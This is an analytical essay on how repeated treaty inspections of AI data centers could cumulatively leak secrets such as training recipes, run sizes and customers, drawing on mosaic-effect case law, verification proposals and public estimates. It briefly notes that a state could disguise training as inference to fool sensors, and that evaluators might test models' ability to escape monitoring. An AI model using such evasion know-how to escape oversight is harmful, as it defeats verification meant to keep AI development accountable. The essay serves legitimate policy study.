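# The Mosaic Effect and Cumulative Leakage in Repeated Inspections of AI Data Centers

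## The mosaic effect and the idea of inspecting AI data centers

The mosaic effect occurs when pieces of information that are harmless separately reveal something sensitive in combination. Suppose a foreign inspector leaves a data center where a company trains AI with three documents that each look harmless. A delivery list shows 50,000 chips of a well-known type, an electricity log shows power use jumping on March 1 and dropping 90 days later, and a booking sheet shows that one customer had the whole building for that period. The chip's manufacturer publishes its speed, say 10¹⁵ operations per second, and engineers know that a large training run achieves perhaps 40 percent of that. Multiplying 50,000 chips by 10¹⁵ operations per second, by 0.4 and by the 7.8 million seconds in 90 days gives the size of the training run, about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which the company may never have disclosed.

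Governments have dealt with this problem in their own files for decades. A treaty that repeatedly sent inspectors to AI data centers would raise it in a new form, because each visit would add a little to the information already revealed.

### From intelligence work to the courts

The idea comes from American intelligence agencies, whose analysts warned that unclassified fragments could give away an operation once somebody fitted them together. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gave an early statement of it in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Antiwar protesters had sued to find out whether the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had picked up their international messages under two programs called Minaret and Shamrock. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows it to keep evidence out of court when disclosure would harm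 national security. The trial court accepted the claim for Minaret but not for Shamrock, because so much about Shamrock had already leaked. The D.C. Circuit accepted it for both. The judges reasoned that the leaks had not identified the targets, so revealing whether the protesters' messages had been intercepted could still help a foreign intelligence service. They likened modern intelligence gathering to "the construction of a mosaic" out of thousands of innocuous-looking pieces.

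The protesters had asked for what was in effect a yes or a no, and the court treated even that as a usable piece. What mattered was how much the answer would add to the earlier leaks, which did not settle the matter by themselves. The same comparison applies to inspections, where the baseline is what a capable outsider already knows or can infer without an inspection. The court applied the idea again to intelligence information in *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), and the Department of Justice has described the result as the "jigsaw puzzle" or "mosaic" approach.

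A less famous case more closely resembles repeated inspections. In the Third Circuit's *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense through Defense Logistics Agency* (1987), a Quaker organization requested the Pentagon's Technical Abstract Bulletins under the Freedom of Information Act. The bulletins came out every two weeks and listed classified and restricted research reports by title, author, contract number and subject, sometimes with a summary. No single entry was secret, but the Pentagon argued that a reader of the whole series could work out where American weapons research was heading.

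The Quakers reasonably replied that a project drops out of the bulletins both when the Pentagon abandons it and when it succeeds and becomes too secret to list, so a reader could not tell which had happened. The Third Circuit answered that a hostile state would still know that one of the two had happened, and could direct its spies at that project. The judges added that the order and dates of a series of documents might reveal damaging information absent from the documents themselves. They accepted the theory but sent the case back to the trial court to resolve disputed facts.

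Monthly inspection reports, like a fortnightly bulletin, can reveal information through what they leave out. Readers can learn something when a type of equipment appears in five reports but not the sixth, or when a company answers a question five times and then declines. A release therefore means any item of information that leaves the host because of an inspection, including a refusal to answer. The host is the state or company whose data center is inspected. The inspector is the person or body that checks compliance, together with any government that receives the findings.

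### The compilation rule

American officials do not need a judge to recognize a mosaic. Presidents since Truman have set the rules for classification by executive order, and the Reagan order that applied in the Quakers' case already covered information that could do damage "in the context of other information". The current text, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), is more exact. Under its section 1.7(e), the compilation rule, officials may classify a collection of individually unclassified items if the collection reveals an additional association or relationship, on two conditions:

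1. The association or relationship itself meets the order's standards for classification.
2. The individual items do not otherwise reveal it.

The first condition applies the full ordinary test for classification. An official with the proper authority must make the decision, and the information must belong to the US government, come from work done by or for it, or be under its control. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as technological matters relating to national security or the vulnerabilities of infrastructure, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. Under the second condition, if a single paper reveals the secret, officials should classify that paper.

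The three papers from the data center satisfy the second condition, since none of them contains the size of the training run. The first condition is harder to meet. A private company's electricity log is not obviously under government control, and the Obama administration also barred officials from using classification to restrain competition. Much of what an AI company would want to hide is its training recipe, meaning the choices of model design, data, settings and hardware use that make a training run succeed. The treaty itself or commercial law would need to protect a good part of that. The compilation rule is therefore more useful as a way of thinking about AI inspections than as the law governing them, and a host outside the United States would have its own rules.

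The order also allows officials to reclassify information that the government has declassified and released to the public only if, among other conditions, they can reasonably recover it without drawing undue attention to it. A foreign government that has had a copy of an inspection report for a year is unlikely to return it, and would probably remember what it said even if it did, so any test for a mosaic has to come before the release.

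The order is still in force, as far as official statements show. The Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act records that the Trump and Biden administrations both retained it. In August 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, confirmed in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* that the order defines the rules. A month later, Lauren Harper wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* that the system still runs almost entirely on executive orders, with nuclear weapons information as the main exception. A future president could therefore rewrite the compilation rule without Congress.

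In a 2017 case cited by the Department of Justice, a judge applied the idea even to printouts from Westlaw, a commercial legal database. The judge found it reasonable to withhold them because together they could reveal security information that was not evident from each document alone. Critics complain that such a flexible argument can justify hiding almost anything. The effect is real, though, and it also occurs with photographs. Photographs from a presidential visit to Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2008 happened to show control screens, and researchers used the screens to deduce how the plant had arranged its centrifuges. The security expert Ralph Langner matched the arrangement to the structure inside Stuxnet, the malware that attacked the plant.

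### Why a treaty might send inspectors to a data center

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips that work in parallel, along with the power supply, cooling and networks they need. Developers use it to train models, a computation that runs for weeks or months while the model learns from data, and then to serve those models to users. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) projected that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia H100 chips and about 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses.

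Facilities on that scale are hard to conceal, which is much of their appeal to treaty designers. The supply chain is also narrow. Belfield counted one to three companies at many of its steps, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control. He proposed an international agency for AI, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that would eventually carry out audits and inspections. Inspectors might check that nobody was secretly conducting a large training run, had tampered with the chips, or had smuggled them elsewhere. The argument depends on computing power remaining the main driver of progress, and Belfield conceded that major improvements in algorithms, or in training spread over many locations, would weaken it.

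In 2024 the common threshold for extra scrutiny was 10²⁶ operations. An inspector enforcing such a limit needs to know only whether a run was above or below it. The inspector in the example learns the actual number of operations from the three papers, and leakage begins with this extra information.

That gap may be wider for AI than for older weapons. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. A chemical weapons inspector can check whether a substance is present, but an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is difficult without looking closely at the host's work.

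### Routine visits, challenge inspections and continuous monitoring

Arms control treaties use several kinds of checking, and each leaves a different trail of information.

A routine inspection is a regular visit to a site that the host has declared. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The host knows roughly what the inspectors will ask and can prepare. But inspectors who ask the same questions at every visit can compare the answers over time.

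In a challenge inspection, a treaty member that suspects a violation demands a check at a place it names, usually at short notice, so the host has less time to put sensitive things out of sight. The demand also gives the host a hint of what the accuser knows. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have tended not to use this right when a great power backs the suspect. They propose that unusual patterns of computing use trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

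Continuous monitoring replaces visits with a permanent presence of people or instruments. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The IAEA relies on cameras, seals and data links. For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of computing as the main layer, using sources such as power-grid data and patterns of cloud use, with on-site inspection as the backstop. They have good verification reasons for this, but a permanent data feed also gives an outsider the longest series of data to study.

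In any type of inspection, the parties can agree on managed access, which means restrictions, such as covered equipment or limited routes, that protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the term for its challenge inspections. In a data center, inspectors might count racks from a marked aisle while sheets hide the network cabling. This can work well for a single visit but is less certain to work over several, because inspectors remember the earlier route and may notice that a covered object has grown. Inspectors may also leave for other jobs, and the people best qualified to inspect one company's data center are people its competitors would like to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

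### The position in December 2026

No treaty known to be in force as of December 2026 provides for inspections of AI data centers. Earlier in the year, Andersson Sundén and colleagues treated an AI treaty as a hypothetical and set aside the question of whether the United States and China could ever agree on one. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, but the United States and China did not. The call promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

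Nobody has measured what information a treaty inspection of an AI data center gives away. Estimates have to rest on written proposals, the record of other arms control regimes, classification practice and the mathematics of privacy, and some of these are better evidence than others. For instance, the inspection of a missile factory shows what two rivals once tolerated at the gate, but very little about what a power log reveals about a training run.

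### How leakage can grow

Cumulative leakage is the amount by which all releases together improve an outsider's knowledge of a secret beyond the baseline. It can grow over time at a single site. A year of electricity meter readings reveals when each large job started, paused and restarted, which a single reading cannot do. Subtracting last month's chip count from this month's gives the size of an unreported delivery.

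The mosaic can also grow across sites. An inspector who sees an unusual cooling system in one building might be looking at a local experiment, but finding it in five buildings shows that it is company policy. How far such comparisons go depends on who inspects. In a database of 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that two-party treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors in 95 percent of cases, while treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors in 47 percent. Such an institution would see the data centers of several rival companies and states, and could make comparisons that no single host could.

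Leakage can also grow when someone combines the host's disclosures with outside sources. The calculation from the three papers needed a chip speed from the manufacturer and a rule of thumb from engineers, neither of which the host had released. Even a host that keeps a full list of everything it has handed over can misjudge the danger, because the missing information may come out a year later in a supplier's brochure or a former employee's talk.

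## What the host must protect and what each visit gives away

Estimating cumulative leakage requires a list of the secrets the host wants to keep and a list of the information that inspections will release. A host that hasn't listed its secrets tends to call everything sensitive. If it hasn't listed the releases, it tends to count the written reports but overlook what the cameras record.

The host should describe each secret precisely enough that someone could score an outsider's guess at it. "Our training plans" is too vague, but "the start date of the next large training run, to within two weeks" is precise enough. The host should also record who would gain from learning each secret and when the secret will lose its value, because a leak after that date does little harm.

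In the fall of 2026 Anthropic had to decide what to protect when METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the group publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they covered. Anthropic had agreed to this assessment, and it would presumably withhold more from an inspector who reported to a rival government.

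### The secrets and how long they last

A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learns during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid to train it. Their value falls as other models catch up, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* give a rough idea of how fast this happens in one field. In October 2026, the best model that anyone could download was six to seven months behind the closed models in cyber capabilities. As long as customers use the model, a thief could also search the weights for flaws, so a host might reasonably want to protect them for longer than that lag.

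The size and timing of training runs are less sensitive secrets, but AI companies still guard them. Companies usually keep the computation behind each model secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). It describes an exception, in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each and conceded that disclosing this had a competitive downside. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of how well his company's models predict text and wrote that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

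Plans for a future run lose most of their value once the model is on sale, but that can take months. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic had three unreleased internal models in early December 2026, dated August, September and November. A host may also disclose the timing of a run voluntarily. According to the same report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. The list of secrets therefore needs a date, and somebody has to revise it when the host changes its mind about what to keep secret.

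The host must protect its customers' secrets, which are not entirely its own. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a future treaty might have to cover that work too. A retailer may not care who knows which chatbot it rented last year, but an intelligence agency might want to hide its choice of supplier for decades.

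Physical weak points include the place where the power lines enter, a cooling pump without a spare and a door that the guards cannot see. Information about a weak point stays useful until the host rebuilds that part of the site, which may not happen for many years. It would help a saboteur a great deal but be of little use to a competing AI company, so the harm from a photograph of a weak point depends on who obtains it.

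### Why the training recipe has become more valuable

A stolen training recipe could be valuable to a rival that already has plenty of chips, because better models don't come from more chips alone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. 机器之心 reported that he thought a developer might even stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ operations. A thief with no chips would gain little from the recipe, however. Kaplan called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards) all consume it.

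Anthropic's figures show how much a model's capabilities can improve without better pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The index combines many tests. A company's own index is not neutral evidence, but OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

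The leading companies put a lot of computing power into experiments to learn which recipes work best before they commit to a long training run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A rival that knew the results could skip many of those experiments. Even a list of the ideas that did not work would save it nearly as much time.

Choices about data seem to be a large part of the recipe. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public model recipe and one public training dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on various combinations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and settings made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or somewhat less than a doubling each year. At that rate, a two-year-old recipe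 needs about 3.5 times as much computation as a current one for the same result, so it is dated but still has some value.

This estimate of a recipe's lifetime is uncertain. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth as many as a run of 10²⁶, and the researchers had no access to the companies' private methods. Recipes may also be going out of date faster now. Radar Digital reported that METR estimated OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025.

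Many algorithmic improvements also help more in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers in which one design saves almost nothing in a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A leaked recipe of this kind would be most useful to a rival that already has huge data centers, as the other side in a treaty between great powers would.

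The size of a training run can also reveal something about the training recipe. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, and inspection records show that one took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and the other 2 × 10²⁶. The first company's recipe appears to be about four times as efficient, so a rival with access to the records would know which company's engineers to try to hire.

Algorithmic progress will probably also make inspectors want to see more. If strong models need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a treaty that limits only the size of training runs will miss them. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ instead, according to IT之家. The company also wants independent evaluators inside the labs to examine models' capabilities, their ability to escape monitoring, and how much of the research AI does by itself. These checks would bring inspectors much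 closer to the training recipe than counting chips does.

### What inspectors would receive

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) begins with a low-tech scheme that states could set up soon. Each state declares its data centers and enters the owner and location of every AI chip in a registry. Inspectors visit to look for a random sample of the chips by their unique identifiers. Between visits, cameras show whether anyone adds, removes or modifies a chip. The host gives away the number and types of its chips and, over time, a record of deliveries and repairs. Scher and Thiergart want the cameras to focus on chips, but a camera pointed at a rack will probably also record the cables and pipes around it.

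A chip count does not show what the chips compute. Data center operators could therefore keep a registry of the jobs the chips run. Inspectors would check it and calculate whether enough unexplained chip-hours remained for a forbidden training run. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe such a registry in detail, although they designed theirs for company disclosures that a private auditor would verify. For a research job, it would record the owner, chip type, time window, code and datasets. For a customer's job, it would record the account key, the model and, unless the customer's terms forbid keeping it, the transcript.

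One line of their made-up sample log puts a researcher's user name next to 96,000 chip-hours, a training script and a dataset named "web-mix-v9". The dataset's name alone suggests that there were eight earlier mixtures. The public would see much less than the auditor. About every two weeks, the company would publish how it had divided its computing power, for example 64 percent for capabilities research and 19 percent for serving customers. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own compute allocation, so a host may decide that this information is not worth hiding.

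Partial re-running is one way to catch lies in a registry. The host supplies enough information to repeat part of a declared job in a data center that both sides trust, and the trusted center reports only whether the results match. In principle, the inspector learns a single bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. But the trusted center needs the code, and Scher and Thiergart warn that access to code exposes the model's weights and design. They think governments might one day guard this information as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. The list of releases should therefore include both the answer and the material given to the trusted center, because a flaw in the center would expose that material.

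Sensors avoid some of this. They can measure how much power a chip draws, how much data it exchanges with its neighbors and how hard it is working, and analysts can try to tell from these measurements whether it is training a model. Power logs and physical emissions are known to leak information unintentionally, so the host must protect them even when nobody plans to study them. A state could easily fool the sensor analysis by making its training 20 percent slower so that it looked like ordinary use of a finished model. Scher and Thiergart propose letting an inspector read the code once while measuring the power draw, then comparing later readings with that baseline. The host avoids repeated code reviews but still has to allow the first one.

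In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest combining power sensors with re-running part of the computation on physically secured chips. They also suggest network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips. The raw traffic would reveal far more to an inspector than a power log, because it can include code and parts of the model. Their design therefore relies on confidential analysis, and both sides vet the taps beforehand.

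Staff are a simpler source of information. Baker and colleagues would use whistleblowers and interviews, both of which have precedents and need little new technology. They worry mostly about whether guilty employees can lie convincingly, while the host worries that honest employees will say too much. An engineer explaining why a job stopped may mention a failed experiment, and the host can't make that answer less precise afterward, as it could by rounding a power reading.

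A less revealing option is to restrict what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping them into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. A pod could still answer users' text questions but could not usefully join a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the network equipment and watch it with cameras, but they would not need to see the code. The host would lose flexibility, because the limits might prevent the pods from handling images and video.

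The schemes that best protect confidential information are also the least ready. Harack and colleagues propose special verification hardware inside data centers and a mutually verified data center for privacy-preserving computations. They judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data center computing this way today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues likewise think that states could get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until research advances substantially. Scher and Thiergart find it reassuring that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, but this is a problem for the host because a treaty signed soon would rely on the methods that reveal the most.

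### Which release bears on which secret

The marks in this table are judgments based on how each method works, since nobody has measured the leakage. "Direct" means the release can contain the secret or a substantial part of it. "Indirect" means the release helps an outsider infer the secret when combined with other information. A dash means the release adds little.

| Release | Weights | Training recipe | Size and timing of runs | Customers | Physical weak points |
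|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and identifiers | – | Indirect | Indirect | – | Indirect |
| Camera footage | – | Indirect | Indirect | – | Direct |
| Workload registry | – | Direct | Direct | Direct | – |
| Material for partial re-running | Direct | Direct | Direct | Indirect | – |
| Pass/fail answer from re-running | – | Indirect | Indirect | – | – |
| Power and bandwidth readings | – | Indirect | Direct | Indirect | Indirect |
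| Raw data from network taps | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct | – |
| Staff interviews | – | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct |

Every row of the table has a mark for two secrets, the recipe and the size and timing of runs. Half of the recipe's marks are "indirect", which is typical of the mosaic effect, where no single release looks like the problem. Weights are much easier to protect because only two releases can contain them, the re-running material and the network traffic. A host that keeps both secure has removed most of the risk.

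The table leaves out refusals to answer, which can reveal information about any of the secrets and need their own entries on the list of releases.

### Why a limit that protects weights may not protect a recipe

A model's weights are far larger than the recipe for training it. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, has weights of 560 billion bits, or 70 gigabytes. Suppose the most useful part of the recipe consists of 20 settings, such as the number of layers, the learning rate and the proportion of computer code in the training data. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 values, which is enough for many settings. At 10 bits each, the 20 settings come to 200 bits, so the weights are 2.8 billion times larger.

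If the host allows no more than one megabyte, or 8 million bits, to leave the building at each visit, an inspector would need 70,000 visits to carry out the weights. The 20 settings could leave on the first visit, using only 1/40,000 of its allowance. The inspector could also memorize them without much difficulty, since each setting is 10 bits, about as much information as a three-digit number.

A partial leak of a recipe is also more useful than a partial leak of weights. Half of a model's weights will not normally run as a model, but half of the settings can still save a rival many experiments. If published papers have already narrowed each setting to eight plausible values, the rival needs only 3 bits per setting, or 60 bits rather than the full 200.

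Real recipes are larger than this. A dataset can be bigger than the model trained on it, and Anthropic runs thousands of environments for reinforcement learning, according to 机器之心. No inspector could memorize all of that. But a capable rival has its own datasets and engineers, and may mainly want to know which of its options to choose. Limiting the volume of outgoing data helps protect the weights, but protecting a recipe requires someone to review what the data could reveal.

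### An invented regime for calculations

Numbers are easier to follow with a fixed example. Suppose one host has four data centers, and the same inspector visits each of them every quarter for three years. That makes 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 visits. Each visit produces the following releases:

- the number of AI chips on the site
- a power band 50 megawatts wide, so that a site drawing 312 megawatts appears as "300 to 350"
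- the share of chip time spent on training, with random noise added, so that a true 60 percent might appear as 57 or 64
- pass/fail results for the treaty's checks.

No state has proposed exactly this regime, but its parts are realistic enough. The chip count comes from Scher and Thiergart's low-tech scheme, and the training share resembles Dean and Larsen's compute disclosures, though theirs would be far more frequent. A disclosure every two weeks would produce 78 figures in three years, compared with 12 per site in this regime.

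Each visit releases little information. Suppose that each site has room for 500,000 chips and 500 megawatts, that the inspector reports the training share in whole percentages, and that there are three pass/fail checks. The chip count can then carry at most about 19 bits, the power band a little over 3, the training share nearly 7 and the checks 3. The total is about 32 bits per visit, or roughly 1,500 bits over all 48 visits. That maximum is too small to give away the host's weights, but it is still more than seven times the size of the 200-bit recipe.

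Most of those bits would have little to do with the recipe. A chip count does not contain a learning rate, and each quarter's count will usually be close to the last, so it adds little new information. The ceiling is the most the forms could hold, and the actual leakage depends on what an outsider can infer from them. A real regime would also leak information through cameras, interviews and what inspectors remember from walking through the building, which this one leaves out.

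## What outsiders already know from papers, satellites and supply chains

Only knowledge beyond the baseline counts as leakage, so someone has to estimate the baseline before the first inspection. Much of it is easy to find. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives six sources for the power capacity of OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas. The figures range from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the research group settled on 147. An inspection report that put a building between 100 and 150 megawatts would add little. But outsiders cannot learn the date of OpenAI's next training run from turbines and cooling units, so a report that revealed it would leak nearly the whole secret.

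### How to estimate the baseline

The host can estimate the baseline by having people try to guess its secrets. It recruits analysts who have never worked for it, gives them its list of secrets and lets them spend a few weeks with public sources. For each secret, they give a best guess and a range that they are 80 percent sure contains the answer. An employee who knows the true values scores the guesses, and the host dates and files the scores. Later, a second team of similar ability gets the same sources plus everything the inspections have released. The difference between the two teams' scores is an estimate of the leakage, but a rough one unless each team is fairly large, because two analysts with the same papers can easily disagree.

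The baseline must exclude anything inspections have revealed. Otherwise a chip count that an inspection reveals in March counts as something outsiders "already know" by June, and the host measures only the leakage added since the previous year. Information from other sources, such as a supplier's press release, belongs in the baseline, so the host needs a new estimate perhaps once a year.

The host also has to decide which outsider it is worried about. A foreign intelligence service knows more than the public, and the host can only guess how much. The public baseline will often overstate the leakage to such a service, because the service already knows some of what is released. But it can also understate the leakage. For example, a training run's utilization is the share of the chips' top speed that it achieves. A service that has the chip count and the dates could use this figure to calculate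 the size of the run, while it is not much use to a reader who doesn't know how many chips took part.

### Satellite images

A data center's chips are indoors, but most of its cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations are outside, where commercial satellites can photograph them. Analysts can usually identify this equipment at a resolution of 50 centimeters per pixel, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026). A recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars, and older ones are often free.

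Epoch AI uses such images to estimate power. Its analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products then estimates each unit's capacity. The analysts multiply this by the number of units to get the heat that the site can remove, then divide by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies to get the power available for computing. They estimate the number of chips by dividing that power by what each chip draws, including its share of the power used by the servers and network. For chips from makers other than Nvidia, they assume 1.74 times the chip's own rating, so 100 megawatts would support about 57,000 such chips rated at 1,000 watts.

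One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, from which the model calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit gave almost exactly the same figure. The group expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if it estimates 200 megawatts, the true value is probably between about 143 and 280. Errors may be larger at unfamiliar kinds of sites because the group tuned the model partly on the same reference data it used to check it.

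Serious errors usually come from misidentifying equipment. Analysts at Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips. Estimates for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, based on its cooling equipment, ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300.

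Satellite images show construction better than operation. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists checked an image from earlier that month and found that the foundations were still unfinished. The steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August, although Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Images taken before the roof goes on may also show how many rows of racks the building will hold. Those images stay in archives, so if a host covers its racks during an inspection, outsiders may already be able to estimate their layout.

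Once the building is finished, ordinary images show little more than parked cars. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number and type of chips and the power in use are hard to determine from satellite images. The Federation replied that images still support broad estimates of capacity, which is true but mostly doesn't rebut the point about power use. Thermal images may show when a site is busy by capturing heat from its chillers and substations, and SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can take them at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. If this works, a host will have to count some of its operating schedule as part of the baseline.

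### Permits and grid filings

American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators. The application lists the generators and their capacity, and often includes the owner, the address, the number of planned buildings and blueprints. Developers usually size the generators to cover the site's peak demand, but Epoch AI warns that this is becoming less true of the largest sites. Grid operators and tax authorities also publish useful documents.

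A permit describes a plan or a legal limit, and the company may build something different. In Memphis, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in 2024, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After complaints, the company began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from that October showed 12. An outsider relying on the permit would have underestimated the site's gas power in the spring and overestimated it in the fall.

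Much less public information is also available about data centers in some countries than in others. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* relies partly on regulatory filings, while its *Huawei Horinger*, about a site in Inner Mongolia, relies only on satellite images, company disclosures and data on chips. If the United States and China agreed to identical inspections, the same inspection report could therefore leak more about a Chinese site than about an American one. Many sites have no public estimate. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 percent.

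### Chip sales, customs records and spending

How much a site can compute depends on its chips as well as its power. The Omaha site has an estimated 237 megawatts for computing and the equivalent of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 840 per megawatt. Horinger has 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000, or about 480 per megawatt. The difference comes from the chips. Outsiders usually infer which chips a site has by working out from sales which ones the owner bought and assuming that it installed them about three months later.

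Supply chain data is good for estimating total chip shipments. Epoch AI put Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the chips Google designs for AI, at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, according to import data, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. These figures do not show which building the chips went to, and smuggling distorts the national totals. Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, described trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. An inspector who read serial numbers off the racks could establish which chips a site holds and whether they were smuggled.

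Financial reports are another source of totals. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But such a total covers training, experiments and service to customers, and a rival would be more interested in how the spending is divided among them.

Outsiders may have a good estimate of a site's chips and still not know who its customer is. Google DeepMind is listed as the user of the Omaha site, but the listing is labeled "speculative", and deals between AI companies and data center owners are often secret. An inspector who saw a visitor's badge from the AI company, even once, could identify the customer.

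### Technical papers and job advertisements

Technical papers used to be the best source on training runs. If a paper gives the type and number of chips, the training time and the utilization, any reader can calculate how much computation the run used. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how to fill the gaps when a paper omits some of these, for example by assuming that Google used the generation of TPUs that was current that year. This is reasonable, but if a company does something unusual, everyone who makes the same assumption will get the wrong estimate.

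Papers also tend to appear late and to leave out what the company considers valuable. An outsider can learn that a technique exists and still not know whether the latest model uses it.

Job advertisements are weaker evidence, though they can appear earlier. A company that advertises for liquid-cooling technicians in a small town is probably building something there. An advertisement for engineers who can keep one training run going across several distant sites suggests a plan that satellites would not detect. The usual error is to read too much into these advertisements, since companies advertise for projects they later drop and copy old skill requirements into new advertisements.

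### Combining three power estimates

Suppose an inspection report puts a site's power use between 150 and 200 megawatts, a satellite estimate gives 170 to 230, and a supplier's figure implies 160 to 180. If all three ranges are correct, the true value lies where they overlap, between 170 and 180 megawatts. The host thought it was releasing a range 50 megawatts wide, but an outsider who combines the three sources has a range only 10 megawatts wide.

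The inspection added nothing here, however, because the satellite estimate and the supplier's figure already narrow the range to 170 to 180 megawatts. Before the supplier published its figure, the same inspection report would have halved the range, from 170 to 230 megawatts down to 170 to 200. Different bands could also have revealed more. If the treaty had used bands of 125 to 175 and 175 to 225 megawatts, the report would have cut the final range from 10 megawatts wide to 5. A host should therefore check where the edges of its bands fall against the public estimates.

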